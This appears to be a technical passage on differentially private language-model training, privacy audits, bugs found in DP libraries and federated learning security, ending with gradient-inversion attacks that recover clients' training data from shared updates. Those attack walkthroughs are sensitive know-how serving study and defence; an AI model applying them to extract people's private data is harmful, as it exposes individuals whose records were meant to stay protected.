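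Training all the parameters of such a model raises a different problem because each GPU normally holds a full copy of the model. Sharded training splits the parameters, gradients and optimizer data among the GPUs and assembles one layer at a time. On eight 80 GB GPUs, Opacus with full copies could not train 7.5 billion of Llama 3's parameters even with one example per GPU. With sharding and ghost clipping, it could train them with eight examples per GPU.

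That test froze the remaining parameters because Opacus's sharded version doesn't support tied weights, where two layers share one matrix. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that ghost clipping calculates the gradient's length as if each layer contributed to it separately. If two uses of the same matrix each contribute a gradient of (1, 0), the true total is (2, 0), whose squared length is 4. Adding the layers' squared lengths gives only 2, so the code would clip too little and the privacy guarantee would fail.

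### JAX-Privacy's alternative

JAX-Privacy doesn't use ghost clipping. JAX's grad function takes a model's loss function and returns a new function that computes its gradient. JAX-Privacy's clipped_grad works the same way, but the function it returns computes the sum of the clipped per-example gradients. It needs no special rules for different layers, and it handles tied weights without difficulty because it measures each example's complete gradient.

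The microbatch_size setting controls memory use. With a batch of 1,024 and a microbatch size of 32, the code computes 32 gradients in parallel, clips them and adds them to a running total, and it does this 32 times. A smaller microbatch size saves memory but makes less use of the GPU.

In *JAX-Privacy*, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) give three objections to ghost clipping: it must be built into specific kinds of layer, it usually needs two backward passes, and checking that it is correct takes considerable expertise. The tied-weights problem supports the last objection. A privacy bug doesn't crash the program and may even make the model more accurate, so the developer has little reason to suspect it.

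JAX-Privacy also guards against a mismatch between clipping and noise. According to JAX-Privacy's *jax_privacy.clipping.clipped_grad*, the function that clipped_grad returns provides its sensitivity, the most that one unit of data can change its output. If C is 1 and the developer asks for the sum divided by 1,024, the sensitivity is 1/1,024, and the noise should be proportional to it. If the developer later removes the division but keeps the old noise setting, the noise will be 1,024 times too small. Code that reads the sensitivity from the function adjusts the noise automatically. Opacus reduces the same risk by setting up clipping, noise and sampling in a single call to make_private.

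The design also makes research easier. Developers can replace the noise component with one that produces correlated noise, which partly cancels the noise from earlier steps. They can also clip gradients per person by passing all of a person's examples to clipped_grad as one group.

McKenna, Andrew and colleagues compared the speed of both libraries on a 12 GB GPU. The table gives each library's speed as a share of ordinary training speed in the same framework, for models with roughly 1, 10 and 100 million parameters. Opacus has no results for two of the large models.

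| Model | JAX-Privacy, relative to JAX | Opacus, relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, small | 50% | 15% |
| Convolutional network, medium | 48% | 10% |
| Convolutional network, large | 41% | 18% |
| State space model, small | 99% | 19% |
| State space model, medium | 100% | 14% |
| State space model, large | 80% | – |
| Transformer, small | 68% | 64% |
| Transformer, medium | 75% | 64% |
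| Transformer, large | 62% | – |

JAX-Privacy is much faster on the first two kinds of model, but the difference is small on transformers, the design behind most language models. The test used Opacus's default settings, which leave ghost clipping off, so it doesn't show which clipping method is better. For a PyTorch developer training most of a large model on short texts, ghost clipping may be the only method that fits in memory. A developer designing a new kind of layer would benefit more from JAX-Privacy's approach.

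### What privacy costs in data, computing and accuracy

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters under 18 levels of noise. They used the results to predict how best to use a given budget of computing, data and privacy. The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best private model has about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. The computing saved goes into larger batches and more training steps.

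Extra computing also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the predicted gains run out at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. After that, only more data or a larger ε would improve the model much. By the same predictions, a private model with a billion parameters would be best trained on data from about a billion people with ε around 10.

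Private training can also make a language model's output less factually accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then used the model to generate articles on topics from that set and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported.

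| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning with differential privacy lost most of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning, and at ε = 8 it did not improve the model's knowledge of the AI topics. The differences are modest, and the automated checker often disagreed with people about which claims had support. But human annotators also found fewer supported claims in a sample of 30 articles on AI topics from the model trained with ε = 16 than in 30 from the model trained without privacy.

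Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models generated false facts rather than leaving out facts they hadn't learned. Private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong answers more likely. The private models often had better perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, but still made more factual errors, so developers need to test factual accuracy separately.

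### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports that Google trained it with JAX-Privacy's clipping and noise code, on the same 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles that it used for the earlier Gemma 2.

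The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Thirteen trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion such sequences, so δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences, which is looser than usually advised.

Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. Each sequence had about a 1-in-25,000 chance of being in a given batch, so a noise multiplier of 0.614 was enough. To keep the chips evenly loaded, Google padded small batches with blanks and trimmed large ones, and it accounted for the trimming in its privacy calculation. The model processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 for non-private training.

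The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

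Sinha and McKenna (2025), who announced the model in a post also titled *VaultGemma*, judge it as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap to Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training recipe. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which tests recall of individual facts.

### What the guarantee leaves out

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each training sequence, not to each fact or person. If a private fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be nearly the same as if it had not been trained on that sequence, but the model may well learn a fact that appears in many. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately, so ε = 2 weakens to ε = 14 for a one-sequence document with seven copies.

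Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 2B. Both results are consistent with VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which is weak for text with many copies. Removing duplicates before training would help, and where the data records who wrote each text, developers can make the person the unit of privacy.

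The guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used DP-SGD. If a hospital uses DP-SGD to fine-tune a model that was pretrained on web pages without it, the guarantee protects the patients' records but not the web pages. Even VaultGemma uses a tokenizer that Google built without differential privacy.

The ε reported by a privacy accountant covers only what the noisy gradients reveal. JAX-Privacy's `clipped_grad` can also return each example's loss and gradient norm, which developers use to monitor training. These values have no added noise, so publishing them would reveal information about individual records that the reported ε does not include.

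## Errors in differential privacy code and how audits find them

A privacy accountant calculates ε from the developer's settings alone. It does not check whether the training code clips every gradient, adds the right amount of noise or draws its batches as the calculation assumes. If the code does something else, the accountant still prints an ε, but the model doesn't have the privacy guarantee which that ε describes. To find such errors, developers run privacy audits, which test for evidence that a program leaks more than its stated ε and δ allow.

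### Black-box audits

In a black-box audit, the auditor trains many models on a dataset that includes a chosen record, and many more on the same dataset without it. The auditor then uses a membership inference attack to guess whether each model was trained on the record. The attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record that it correctly identifies, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the record that it wrongly identifies as trained with it.

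If the training program is (ε, δ)-differentially private, every possible attack satisfies

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

This is the definition of differential privacy applied to a single event, the attack answering "yes".

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 1%, and δ is small enough to ignore. If ε were 2, the TPR could be at most e² × 1%, or about 7.4%. Rearranging the formula gives ε ≥ ln(0.30 / 0.01), or about 3.4, so a claim of ε = 2 looks false.

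But the auditor measured those rates on a limited number of models, so luck could have inflated the result. Auditors allow for this by using the low end of the confidence interval for the TPR and the high end for the FPR. With 1,000 models of each kind, these bounds are about 27.2% and 1.83%, which give ε ≥ 2.7 with 95% confidence, still enough to refute the claim. With 100 models of each kind, the same observed rates give only ε ≥ 1.4, which is not enough to refute it.

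| Models of each kind | Largest ε refuted by 30% TPR and 1% FPR | Largest ε refuted by a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

An audit that trains 1,000 models with a given record and 1,000 without it cannot refute a claim of ε = 8, even if its attack classifies every model correctly. It would therefore pass a program that made this claim and published its training data in full.

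Auditors also apply the limit to an attack's "no" answers. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) report the larger of the two results in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. They give their attacks far more power than most real attackers have, such as access to the model's parameters after every training step and the ability to insert a gradient of their choice. Differential privacy is supposed to hold against such an attacker, and a weaker one might miss a real leak.

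These audits take a lot of compute because they require many training runs. Annamalai and colleagues needed 17 hours on a cluster with four high-end GPUs to collect a million observations of a small image classifier trained on only 10,000 pictures. Training a large language model thousands of times for a test is not feasible. Some methods need only one training run, but Annamalai and colleagues judged them too imprecise for their purpose.

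Passing an audit proves very little, because the attack may have been too weak, the auditor may have trained too few models, or the leak may appear only with a different record. A developer can at least check that the audit can detect a privacy failure by switching off the noise and running the audit again. If the program still passes, the audit is too weak to be useful.

### Shuffled batches and Poisson accounting

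The most thoroughly measured error in private training is shuffling the data into equal batches while using a privacy accountant that assumes Poisson sampling. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice.

Shuffling gives less protection because the other records can reveal which batch contains the target. Suppose each record contributes one number between −1 and 1, and batches hold 100 records. The target contributes 1 and every other record contributes −1. Every batch then sums to −100 except the target's, which sums to −98. If a blank record that contributes zero replaces the target, that batch sums to −99.

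After noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 is added, a total of −98 is five standard deviations above the other batches, so it usually stands out even among 10,000 of them. A total of −99 is only 2.5 standard deviations above them, and about 60 ordinary batches will reach it by chance.

An attacker can exploit this by answering "yes" whenever any batch is more than 5.5 standard deviations above −100. Chua and colleagues' formulas give this attack a TPR of 31% and an FPR of 0.15%. For the same noise and number of steps, Poisson accounting gives ε = 4 with a δ of about 0.000012, which would allow a TPR of at most 8.4% at that FPR. The true δ for the shuffled version at ε = 4 is at least 0.226, about 19,000 times as large. A fixed data order would give a δ of 0.244, so shuffling adds almost no protection in this case.

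The gap can also be large with more noise. With a noise multiplier of 1 and one pass through the data in 100 batches, Poisson accounting gives ε = 0.73 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Annamalai and colleagues audited a simplified version of shuffled training with these settings and measured an ε of at least 4.01. With no shuffling, ε would be about 4.4.

They then audited 101 combinations of settings from two published studies, one of private image classifiers and one of private language models. The image classifier study reported shuffling the data. The language model study did not mention shuffling, but its code used PyTorch's ordinary data loader. In about two-thirds of the settings, the measured ε was substantially higher than the ε calculated for Poisson sampling. The table shows the largest gaps for four of the datasets.

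| Dataset | ε from Poisson accounting | ε measured with shuffling (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

These figures are for an attacker who chooses the gradient of every record, which would ruin a real model, so Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training runs with weaker attackers. For a small classifier with a Poisson ε of 1.0 and batches of 100, an attacker who planted one gradient in each batch demonstrated an ε of 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the same attacker reached only 0.96. An attacker who could plant only the target's gradient did not exceed the Poisson ε in any setting.

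An auditor who used only that last attacker would have passed code that a stronger attacker could break. The result also suggests that shuffling often does little harm in practice. But ε is supposed to limit the worst case, and a developer who trains with shuffling but publishes the ε calculated for Poisson sampling is claiming a limit that the code can exceed.

Small changes to the shuffling code can make the leak worse. Some programs put records into batches first and then shuffle the batches, so each record always appears with the same neighbours. An attacker who knows the neighbours can recognise the batch. With a Poisson ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 1.00 for this order and 0.09 for ordinary shuffling. They found the wrong order in 290 files on GitHub and the right one in about 10,800. Those files came from ordinary machine-learning projects, where the mistake doesn't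 affect any privacy claim, but developers often build private training on such code.

### Matching the accountant to the batches

Developers can fix the mismatch by changing how the code draws batches. For hardware that needs fixed-size batches, Chua and colleagues propose truncated Poisson sampling, which trims large batches and pads small ones. Google used this method for VaultGemma. The accountant adds a small amount to δ to cover the chance that a batch is too large.

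Chua and colleagues also propose balls-and-bins sampling, which is almost as easy to run as shuffling. It puts each record in one randomly chosen batch, independently of the others, so batch sizes vary and an attacker can no longer infer the target's batch from where the other records are. They prove that this is always at least as private as shuffling. In their tests, it produced models about as accurate as shuffling did with the same noise.

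At first, calculating ε for balls-and-bins sampling required slow simulations. In October 2026, Feldman and Shenfeld published a much faster accountant in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*. It also covers the version Dong and Özgür tested, which places each record in the same number of random batches. In demanding cases, their previous accountant could take more than an hour to produce one accurate answer. In one such case, the new accountant also lowered the proven ε from 0.985 to 0.92 for the same noise. With Gaussian noise, the sampling method's guarantee is slightly better than Poisson sampling's in nearly all settings.

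None of these results solves the problem for ordinary shuffling. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives tight limits for balls-and-bins sampling and a counterexample showing why the same argument fails for shuffled batches of equal size. A developer who has to shuffle can still report the ε for data in a fixed order, because Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling never makes privacy worse, but that ε is usually much higher.

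### Grey-box audits

A black-box audit can show that a program leaks, but not which line of code is at fault. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re:cord-play, a grey-box method that inspects the program's internals as it runs.

A correct private program accesses the data only through steps that add noise, such as adding Gaussian noise to a sum. The rest of the program may use the noisy results but not the data itself. If an auditor forces the noisy steps to return the same results for two neighbouring datasets, the rest of the program should therefore behave identically on both.

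The method runs the program twice. During the run on dataset D, it records the input, settings and output of each noise-adding step, along with the state of the random number generator. During the run on the neighbouring dataset D′, it restores the same random state and makes each step return the output from the first run. The auditor then checks three things:

- The program called the same steps in the same order.
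- Values that should not depend on the data, such as the number of training steps, are equal.
- The inputs to each noise-adding step differ by no more than the sensitivity that the code declared.

Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. D has three records and D′ has four, so the inputs to the noise step are 6 and 8. These differ by 2, so the audit flags the declared sensitivity as too small. Noise that should have given ε = 1 gives only ε = 2. The test takes two short runs on tiny datasets, whereas a black-box audit might need thousands of runs.

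These checks assume that the noise-adding steps work correctly. If a library uses its own implementation of a step, the auditor can run that step alone many times on each recorded input and measure how easily a classifier tells the outputs apart. This black-box audit tests only one component, so it doesn't require retraining the whole model.

### What the grey-box audits found

Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. They stopped auditing each implementation when they found a bug, so the code may contain others. They reported the bugs to the libraries' maintainers, and later versions may have fixed them.

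Several bugs caused the code to add too little noise. SmartNoise SDK, a data analysis library from Microsoft and the OpenDP project, has a function for calculating covariance, which measures how two columns of data vary together. The function limits each value to an allowed range, but then calculates the covariance from the original data. If the limit on income is $200,000, the noise is scaled for that limit, but a billionaire's full income still enters the calculation.

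IBM's Diffprivlib had a similar error in linear regression. The sensitivity of a squared value should come from whichever end of the allowed range is further from zero, but the code used only the lower end. For values between 0 and 100, it calculated a sensitivity of 0² = 0 instead of 100² = 10,000, so it added no noise.

Synthcity, which generates synthetic data, could also end up adding no noise. In its version of the PrivBayes algorithm, the amount of noise is proportional to the number of columns minus a setting called K, so the noise is zero when K equals the number of columns. The same algorithm picks a pair of columns with a randomised private step, but then compares the exact strength of their relationship with a threshold. The result affects the published model, so it leaks information that the privacy accounting left out.

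Developers can also introduce a bug when they port working code. The research code for JAM, another synthetic data algorithm, correctly used a sensitivity of 4, but the version in the Private-PGM library used a smaller value.

Other programs leaked information by taking supposedly public facts from the private data. Diffprivlib's logistic regression builds its list of possible labels from the training set. If only one patient has a rare disease, the disease's presence in the list reveals that the patient's record was in the training set. The dpmm library had a similar flaw because it computed the range of each column from the data.

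Opacus has a subtler version of this problem. Its make_private function calculates the expected batch size from the number of records and divides the noisy gradient sum by it. Under the add/remove convention, the number of records is itself private. If a dataset of ten records trains as a single batch, adding an eleventh changes the divisor from 10 to 11, which shrinks the noise in every parameter's update by about 9%. An attacker who sees the update can measure that change across many parameters. The leak shrinks as the dataset grows, so it matters mainly for small datasets. A user had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, and it was still unfixed when Cebere and colleagues published.

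The code that tracks total privacy loss can be wrong even when the noise is correct. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine could run two private calculations on the same column, each using ε of the privacy budget, but count only one. Opacus had an accounting error in adaptive clipping, which adjusts the cap on gradient length during training. According to a description of the fix on Coveralls, a site that tracks software tests, the accounting code used an internally adjusted noise value instead of the one the user had set, and so reported the wrong ε.

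The accounting error in SmartNoise SQL made analysts use up their allowance of ε sooner than necessary, but it did not weaken anyone's protection. A formula for adding up ε over many queries should contain ln(1/δ), but the code used 1/δ. For δ = 10⁻⁵, this replaces 11.5 with 100,000 under a square root, making that term about 93 times too large. The accountant then falls back on a cruder total, which is higher than it needs to be but still a valid limit.

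Cebere and colleagues found no privacy violations in JAX-Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP, Google's clustering code or OpenDP's versions of two synthetic data algorithms. In the libraries that did have bugs, they found no violations in several other parts, such as Diffprivlib's histogram and clustering tools.

These results don't prove that the code is correct. The tests used small datasets, such as one with 200 rows and two columns, and could miss a bug that appears only with unusual data. The developer also has to mark the values that should stay equal and may overlook one. The method would probably miss the shuffling mismatch too. With the same random state, both runs draw the same batches, and the inputs to each step differ by no more than the declared sensitivity. The error is in the accountant's assumption about how the code chose those batches.

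### Numbers that break the guarantee

Even a correct formula can fail because of how computers store numbers. The mathematics of differential privacy assumes that noise can take any value, but a computer can produce only certain values. If a computer could produce noise only in multiples of 0.3, a true count of 10 could become 10.3 or 10.6, while a count of 11 could become 10.4 or 10.7. Anyone who saw 10.4 would know that the true count was 11 rather than 10, however large the typical noise was.

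Real computers use much finer steps, but Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the same problem affects ordinary code for adding noise. An audit that checks only whether results are high or low would miss it. Developers can prevent it by keeping both the answers and the noise on one fixed grid, so that every noisy result is possible for both datasets.

A predictable random number generator can also undermine privacy, since an attacker who can predict its output can subtract the noise. According to Opacus's *FAQ*, PyTorch's default generator is not secure enough for cryptography. Opacus offers a secure but slower generator, and recommends using the faster one for experiments and the secure one for the final training run.

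Special values cause cruder failures. A computer returns NaN ("not a number") for calculations such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater than a limit returns "false", so code that clips only values above the limit leaves NaN unchanged. Adding NaN to a sum turns the whole sum into NaN, so one such record can ruin the model, and anyone who sees the result knows that the record was there.

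Cebere and colleagues tested several libraries with NaN and infinite values. Both kinds of value caused problems in Opacus, SmartNoise, the two Diffprivlib models they tried, and parts of dpmm and Synthcity. Only Google's library handled them correctly throughout, by removing them or stopping with an error before using any of the privacy budget. The other libraries' developers probably never intended to support such inputs, but developers can't assume that private data will be free of them.

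### The Opacus model that did not train

An error can also preserve privacy but make the trained model useless. In late November 2025, a researcher used Opacus to fine-tune two language models at three values of ε each. Each run used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), so training should have changed only the small matrices that LoRA adds to the model, called an adapter. The six runs took about 45 GPU hours. The loss fell, ε rose as expected, and the program saved its files normally, but all six models were unusable.

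*The DP-LoRA silent corruption*, by Opacus contributor imranahamed, describes how the researcher noticed the problem. A smaller ε means more noise and should produce a worse model, but the results were equally bad at every ε. The researcher compared an adapter weight with its starting value and found that it had not changed.

In May 2026, the researcher reported the problem as issue 820 on Opacus's GitHub page, with a 30-line program that reproduced it. The program failed with version 0.18.1 of PEFT, the Hugging Face library that adds LoRA adapters, but worked with version 0.13.2. The researcher suspected that the newer version had renamed some parameters. But the GitHub user imranahamed found that the relevant code was the same in both versions, and the program worked with every version in between on a computer without a GPU.

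The cause appears to have been the order of the set-up steps. The test program never explicitly moved the model to the GPU. According to imranahamed, the parameters moved there only after Opacus had attached the hooks that collect each example's gradient, which left the hooks on parameters that the model no longer used. One of Opacus's maintainers suggested moving the model to the GPU at the start, and the researcher confirmed that the weights then changed. The safe order is to move the model to the GPU, add the LoRA adapter, switch the model to training mode, and then pass it to Opacus.

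The account describes the model as receiving noise without a useful gradient, but noise alone would have changed the weights. For the weights to stay the same, the updates must not have reached the adapter. The account also doesn't explain why the logged loss fell if the weights stayed the same.

The privacy guarantee was not at risk, because an adapter that never changes cannot reveal its training data. imranahamed recommends saving a copy of one trainable weight, running a single step and checking that the weight has changed, which would have exposed the fault in the first minute. This check doesn't prove that the model is learning, because noise also changes the weights. A developer can test for learning by running a few steps on public data with the noise switched off and checking that the model improves.

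### Does turning off Poisson sampling keep ε valid?

The recommended set-up from the LoRA case sets poisson_sampling=False. Poisson sampling occasionally produces an empty batch, which crashes GPT-2, the language model in the test program. According to imranahamed, the setting makes Opacus draw batches uniformly without replacement, which he calls a valid form of DP-SGD.

Training with that kind of sampling can be differentially private, but its ε is not the one for Poisson sampling, so a developer who uses the setting needs an accountant for the sampling method the code uses. Chua and colleagues cite a result that drawing a random batch of fixed size at each step gives a significantly worse guarantee than Poisson sampling. If the program shuffles the data instead, the gap described above applies.

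Developers can usually avoid empty batches by using a larger expected batch size, without changing the sampling method. The chance of an empty batch is about e^−B, where B is the expected batch size. With B = 4, it is 1.8% at each step, so a long training run will almost certainly hit one. With B = 64, still a small batch for private training, it is less than one in 10²⁷. If one does occur, the code can skip running the model, add noise to a sum of zero and count the step as usual.

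### Preventing the errors

Cebere and colleagues recommend building private programs from components that experts have checked. Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics let a developer combine approved operations and calculate the sensitivity of the result automatically. For example, a developer who limits incomes to $200,000 and then adds them up doesn't have to work out the sensitivity by hand or remember to update it. But moving an existing program to one of these libraries can mean rewriting much of it.

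Developers can add grey-box tests to existing programs and run them automatically whenever the code changes. These tests are fast enough to run alongside ordinary software tests, and would have caught the error in JAM when its code moved to a new library. Separating code that reads private data from code that should not depend on it also helps auditors know where to look and spot stray uses of the original data.

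Libraries can prevent another group of errors by making developers choose what counts as a neighbouring dataset, as Google's accounting library already does. If the guarantee covers replacing a record, the code can treat the number of records as public. If it covers adding or removing one, the developer should supply a public estimate of that number or use part of the privacy budget for a noisy count. The saved settings should include both this choice and the sampling method, so that readers of the reported ε can check that the accountant and the data loader use the same method.

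## Federated learning frameworks and what shared updates reveal

The private training described so far assumes that one organisation holds all the data. In federated learning, each participant, usually called a client, keeps its own data and sends the server only a model update. But the client computes that update from its data, and in some cases the server can reconstruct the data from the update.

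### One round of federated averaging

Most federated training uses federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017. One round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to a group of clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each client returns its new parameters, or the difference between them and the ones it received.
4. The server takes a weighted average of the results, which becomes the model for the next round.

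If client k has nₖ examples and returns parameters θₖ, and the clients in the round have n examples in total, the new model is

θ_new = Σ (nₖ / n) × θₖ.

Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. Weighted by number of scans, the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. A plain average would give 0.37, because the smallest hospital would count as much as the largest.

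To save communication, a client usually takes many training steps before it returns an update. With N examples, batches of size B and E passes through the data, it takes E × N / B steps, so the hospital with 6,000 scans would take 400 steps in two passes with batches of 30. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, contrast this with FedSGD, a simpler scheme in which each client sends the gradient from a single batch. Many published attacks assume FedSGD, which is much easier to attack.

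The clients may be a few institutions, such as hospitals, that know one another, sign contracts and take part in every round. They may also be millions of phones, only a fraction of which join any one round, and a given phone may take part only once.

If differential privacy covers a client's whole update, the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to the number of clients, so with 10,000 phones it is a thousandth of what it would be with ten hospitals. With only ten hospitals, noise that hides a whole hospital would swamp the model, so each hospital usually needs to hide individual patients instead, by adding noise during its own training.

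### What the frameworks switch on by default

The table compares three frameworks in which a server combines updates. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server.

| Framework | Encrypted transport | Client authentication | Differential privacy | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Developer supplies certificates or runs without encryption | Signatures on by default, but any client may join | Optional | Optional |
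| NVIDIA FLARE | On | On, through certificates | Optional filter | Optional |
| OpenFL | On, with self-signed certificates | Each participant needs a certificate | Developer adds it to the training code | Optional since version 1.8 |

Flower leaves the most security setup to the developer. Its basic deployment guide starts the server and clients with the `--insecure` setting, and its *Enable TLS connections* guide shows how to replace that setting with certificates. By default, the server checks a signature on each client's requests, which stops one client from impersonating another, but Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* warns that this does not restrict who can connect. To admit only known clients, the developer has to enable TLS, start the server with another setting and register each client's public key.

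By default, FLARE uses mutual TLS, in which the server and each client verify each other's certificates. An administrator creates a "startup kit" for each participant, containing its certificate and private key. Anyone who copies a participant's kit can pose as that participant.

NVIDIA's security documentation also describes filters that alter an update before it leaves the client, for example by adding noise. A researcher can set a filter for one training job, and a hospital can set one for every job that runs on its machines. The hospital's filters run first, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on the researcher to protect its patients' privacy.

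OpenFL encrypts all connections by default, but its *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements* notes that OpenFL's scripts create only self-signed certificates. Security then depends on how carefully the project guards the signing key and distributes the certificates.

FATE and PySyft don't fit the table well. FATE's protection depends on which algorithm the developer chooses. Some of its algorithms are for companies that hold different facts about the same customers, such as a bank and a shop, and these algorithms homomorphically encrypt the values the companies exchange.

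PySyft began as a tool for federated and encrypted training in PyTorch, but in recent versions the data owner decides whether to run an analyst's code and release the result. Privacy therefore depends largely on how well the owner understands the code. Federated training is still possible, and OpenMined's *Federated Learning (FL)* lists tutorials that train a diabetes model across several owners' servers.

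OpenFL 1.9 can run many existing Flower experiments on its own infrastructure. TensorFlow Federated's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the library as a tool for experiments, with no support for deployment to phones. Google Research's *Parfait* describes a system for use on real devices that combines code from TensorFlow Federated with trusted hardware, so that a phone can check which server software will be able to decrypt its data.

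Encryption in transit and client certificates protect updates from outsiders but not from the server, which decrypts each update and, without secure aggregation, can inspect it.

### Recovering an input from one layer

For some models, reading the data out of a gradient takes only division. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a row of weights wⱼ and adds a bias bⱼ to get each output:

zⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ.

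By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss for a single example are

∂L/∂wⱼ = (∂L/∂zⱼ) × x and ∂L/∂bⱼ = ∂L/∂zⱼ.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels the unknown factor ∂L/∂zⱼ and leaves the input x. Suppose x is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and ∂L/∂zⱼ is −0.4. The client sends a weight gradient of (−0.2, −0.08, −0.04) and a bias gradient of −0.4, and the server divides the first by the second to recover x exactly. This fails if the bias gradient is zero, but the server needs only one row where it is nonzero. If the linear layer comes later in the network, the division gives that layer's input, not the original data.

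With more than one example in the batch, the division returns a mixture of them. If two examples have factors of 0.3 and −0.1, the result is 1.5 times the first minus 0.5 times the second, which usually looks like neither. But many networks follow the linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If one of the layer's outputs is negative for every example but one, only that example contributes to the output's gradient, so the division recovers it.

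*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this to whole batches. Once the server has recovered an example, it computes that example's gradient on its own copy of the model and subtracts it from the total. Some outputs that mixed two examples now contain only one, so the server can recover that one and repeat the process. Before each subtraction, the server checks that the candidate would have produced the gradient it observed, because subtracting a false example would corrupt later recoveries.

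The table shows the average share of a batch that a server recovered without altering the model. HARUS contains measurements from phone motion sensors, and the other datasets contain images.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

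The attack recovers unusual examples first, because they activate outputs that few other examples activate. In a medical dataset, the patients with the rarest measurements might therefore be the most exposed, even when the batch is too large for the attack to recover in full.

These results come from favourable conditions. The network had two layers and random starting weights, and each client sent the gradient of a single step. The experiments also used 64-bit arithmetic, but clients usually send 32-bit or smaller numbers, and the rounding errors might build up over repeated subtractions.

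*SPEAR++* (2025), an attack built on a different method, also recovers batches exactly from linear layers with ReLU. It handles batches ten times as large as its predecessor's, and the paper reports that it tolerates noise from differential privacy and several local steps. But Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put its limit at about 65 examples for a layer with 1,000 outputs.

### Gradient matching in deeper networks

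Most image models begin with convolutions, for which simple division doesn't work. The server can instead search for an image that would have produced the gradient it received. It starts from random noise x′, computes the gradient g(x′) on its own copy of the model, and adjusts x′ to bring g(x′) closer to the client's gradient g*. A common version minimises

1 − (g(x′) · g*) / (‖g(x′)‖ × ‖g*‖) + λ × TV(x′).

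The fraction is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so this term favours smooth images over noise. As in an evasion attack, the model's parameters stay fixed.

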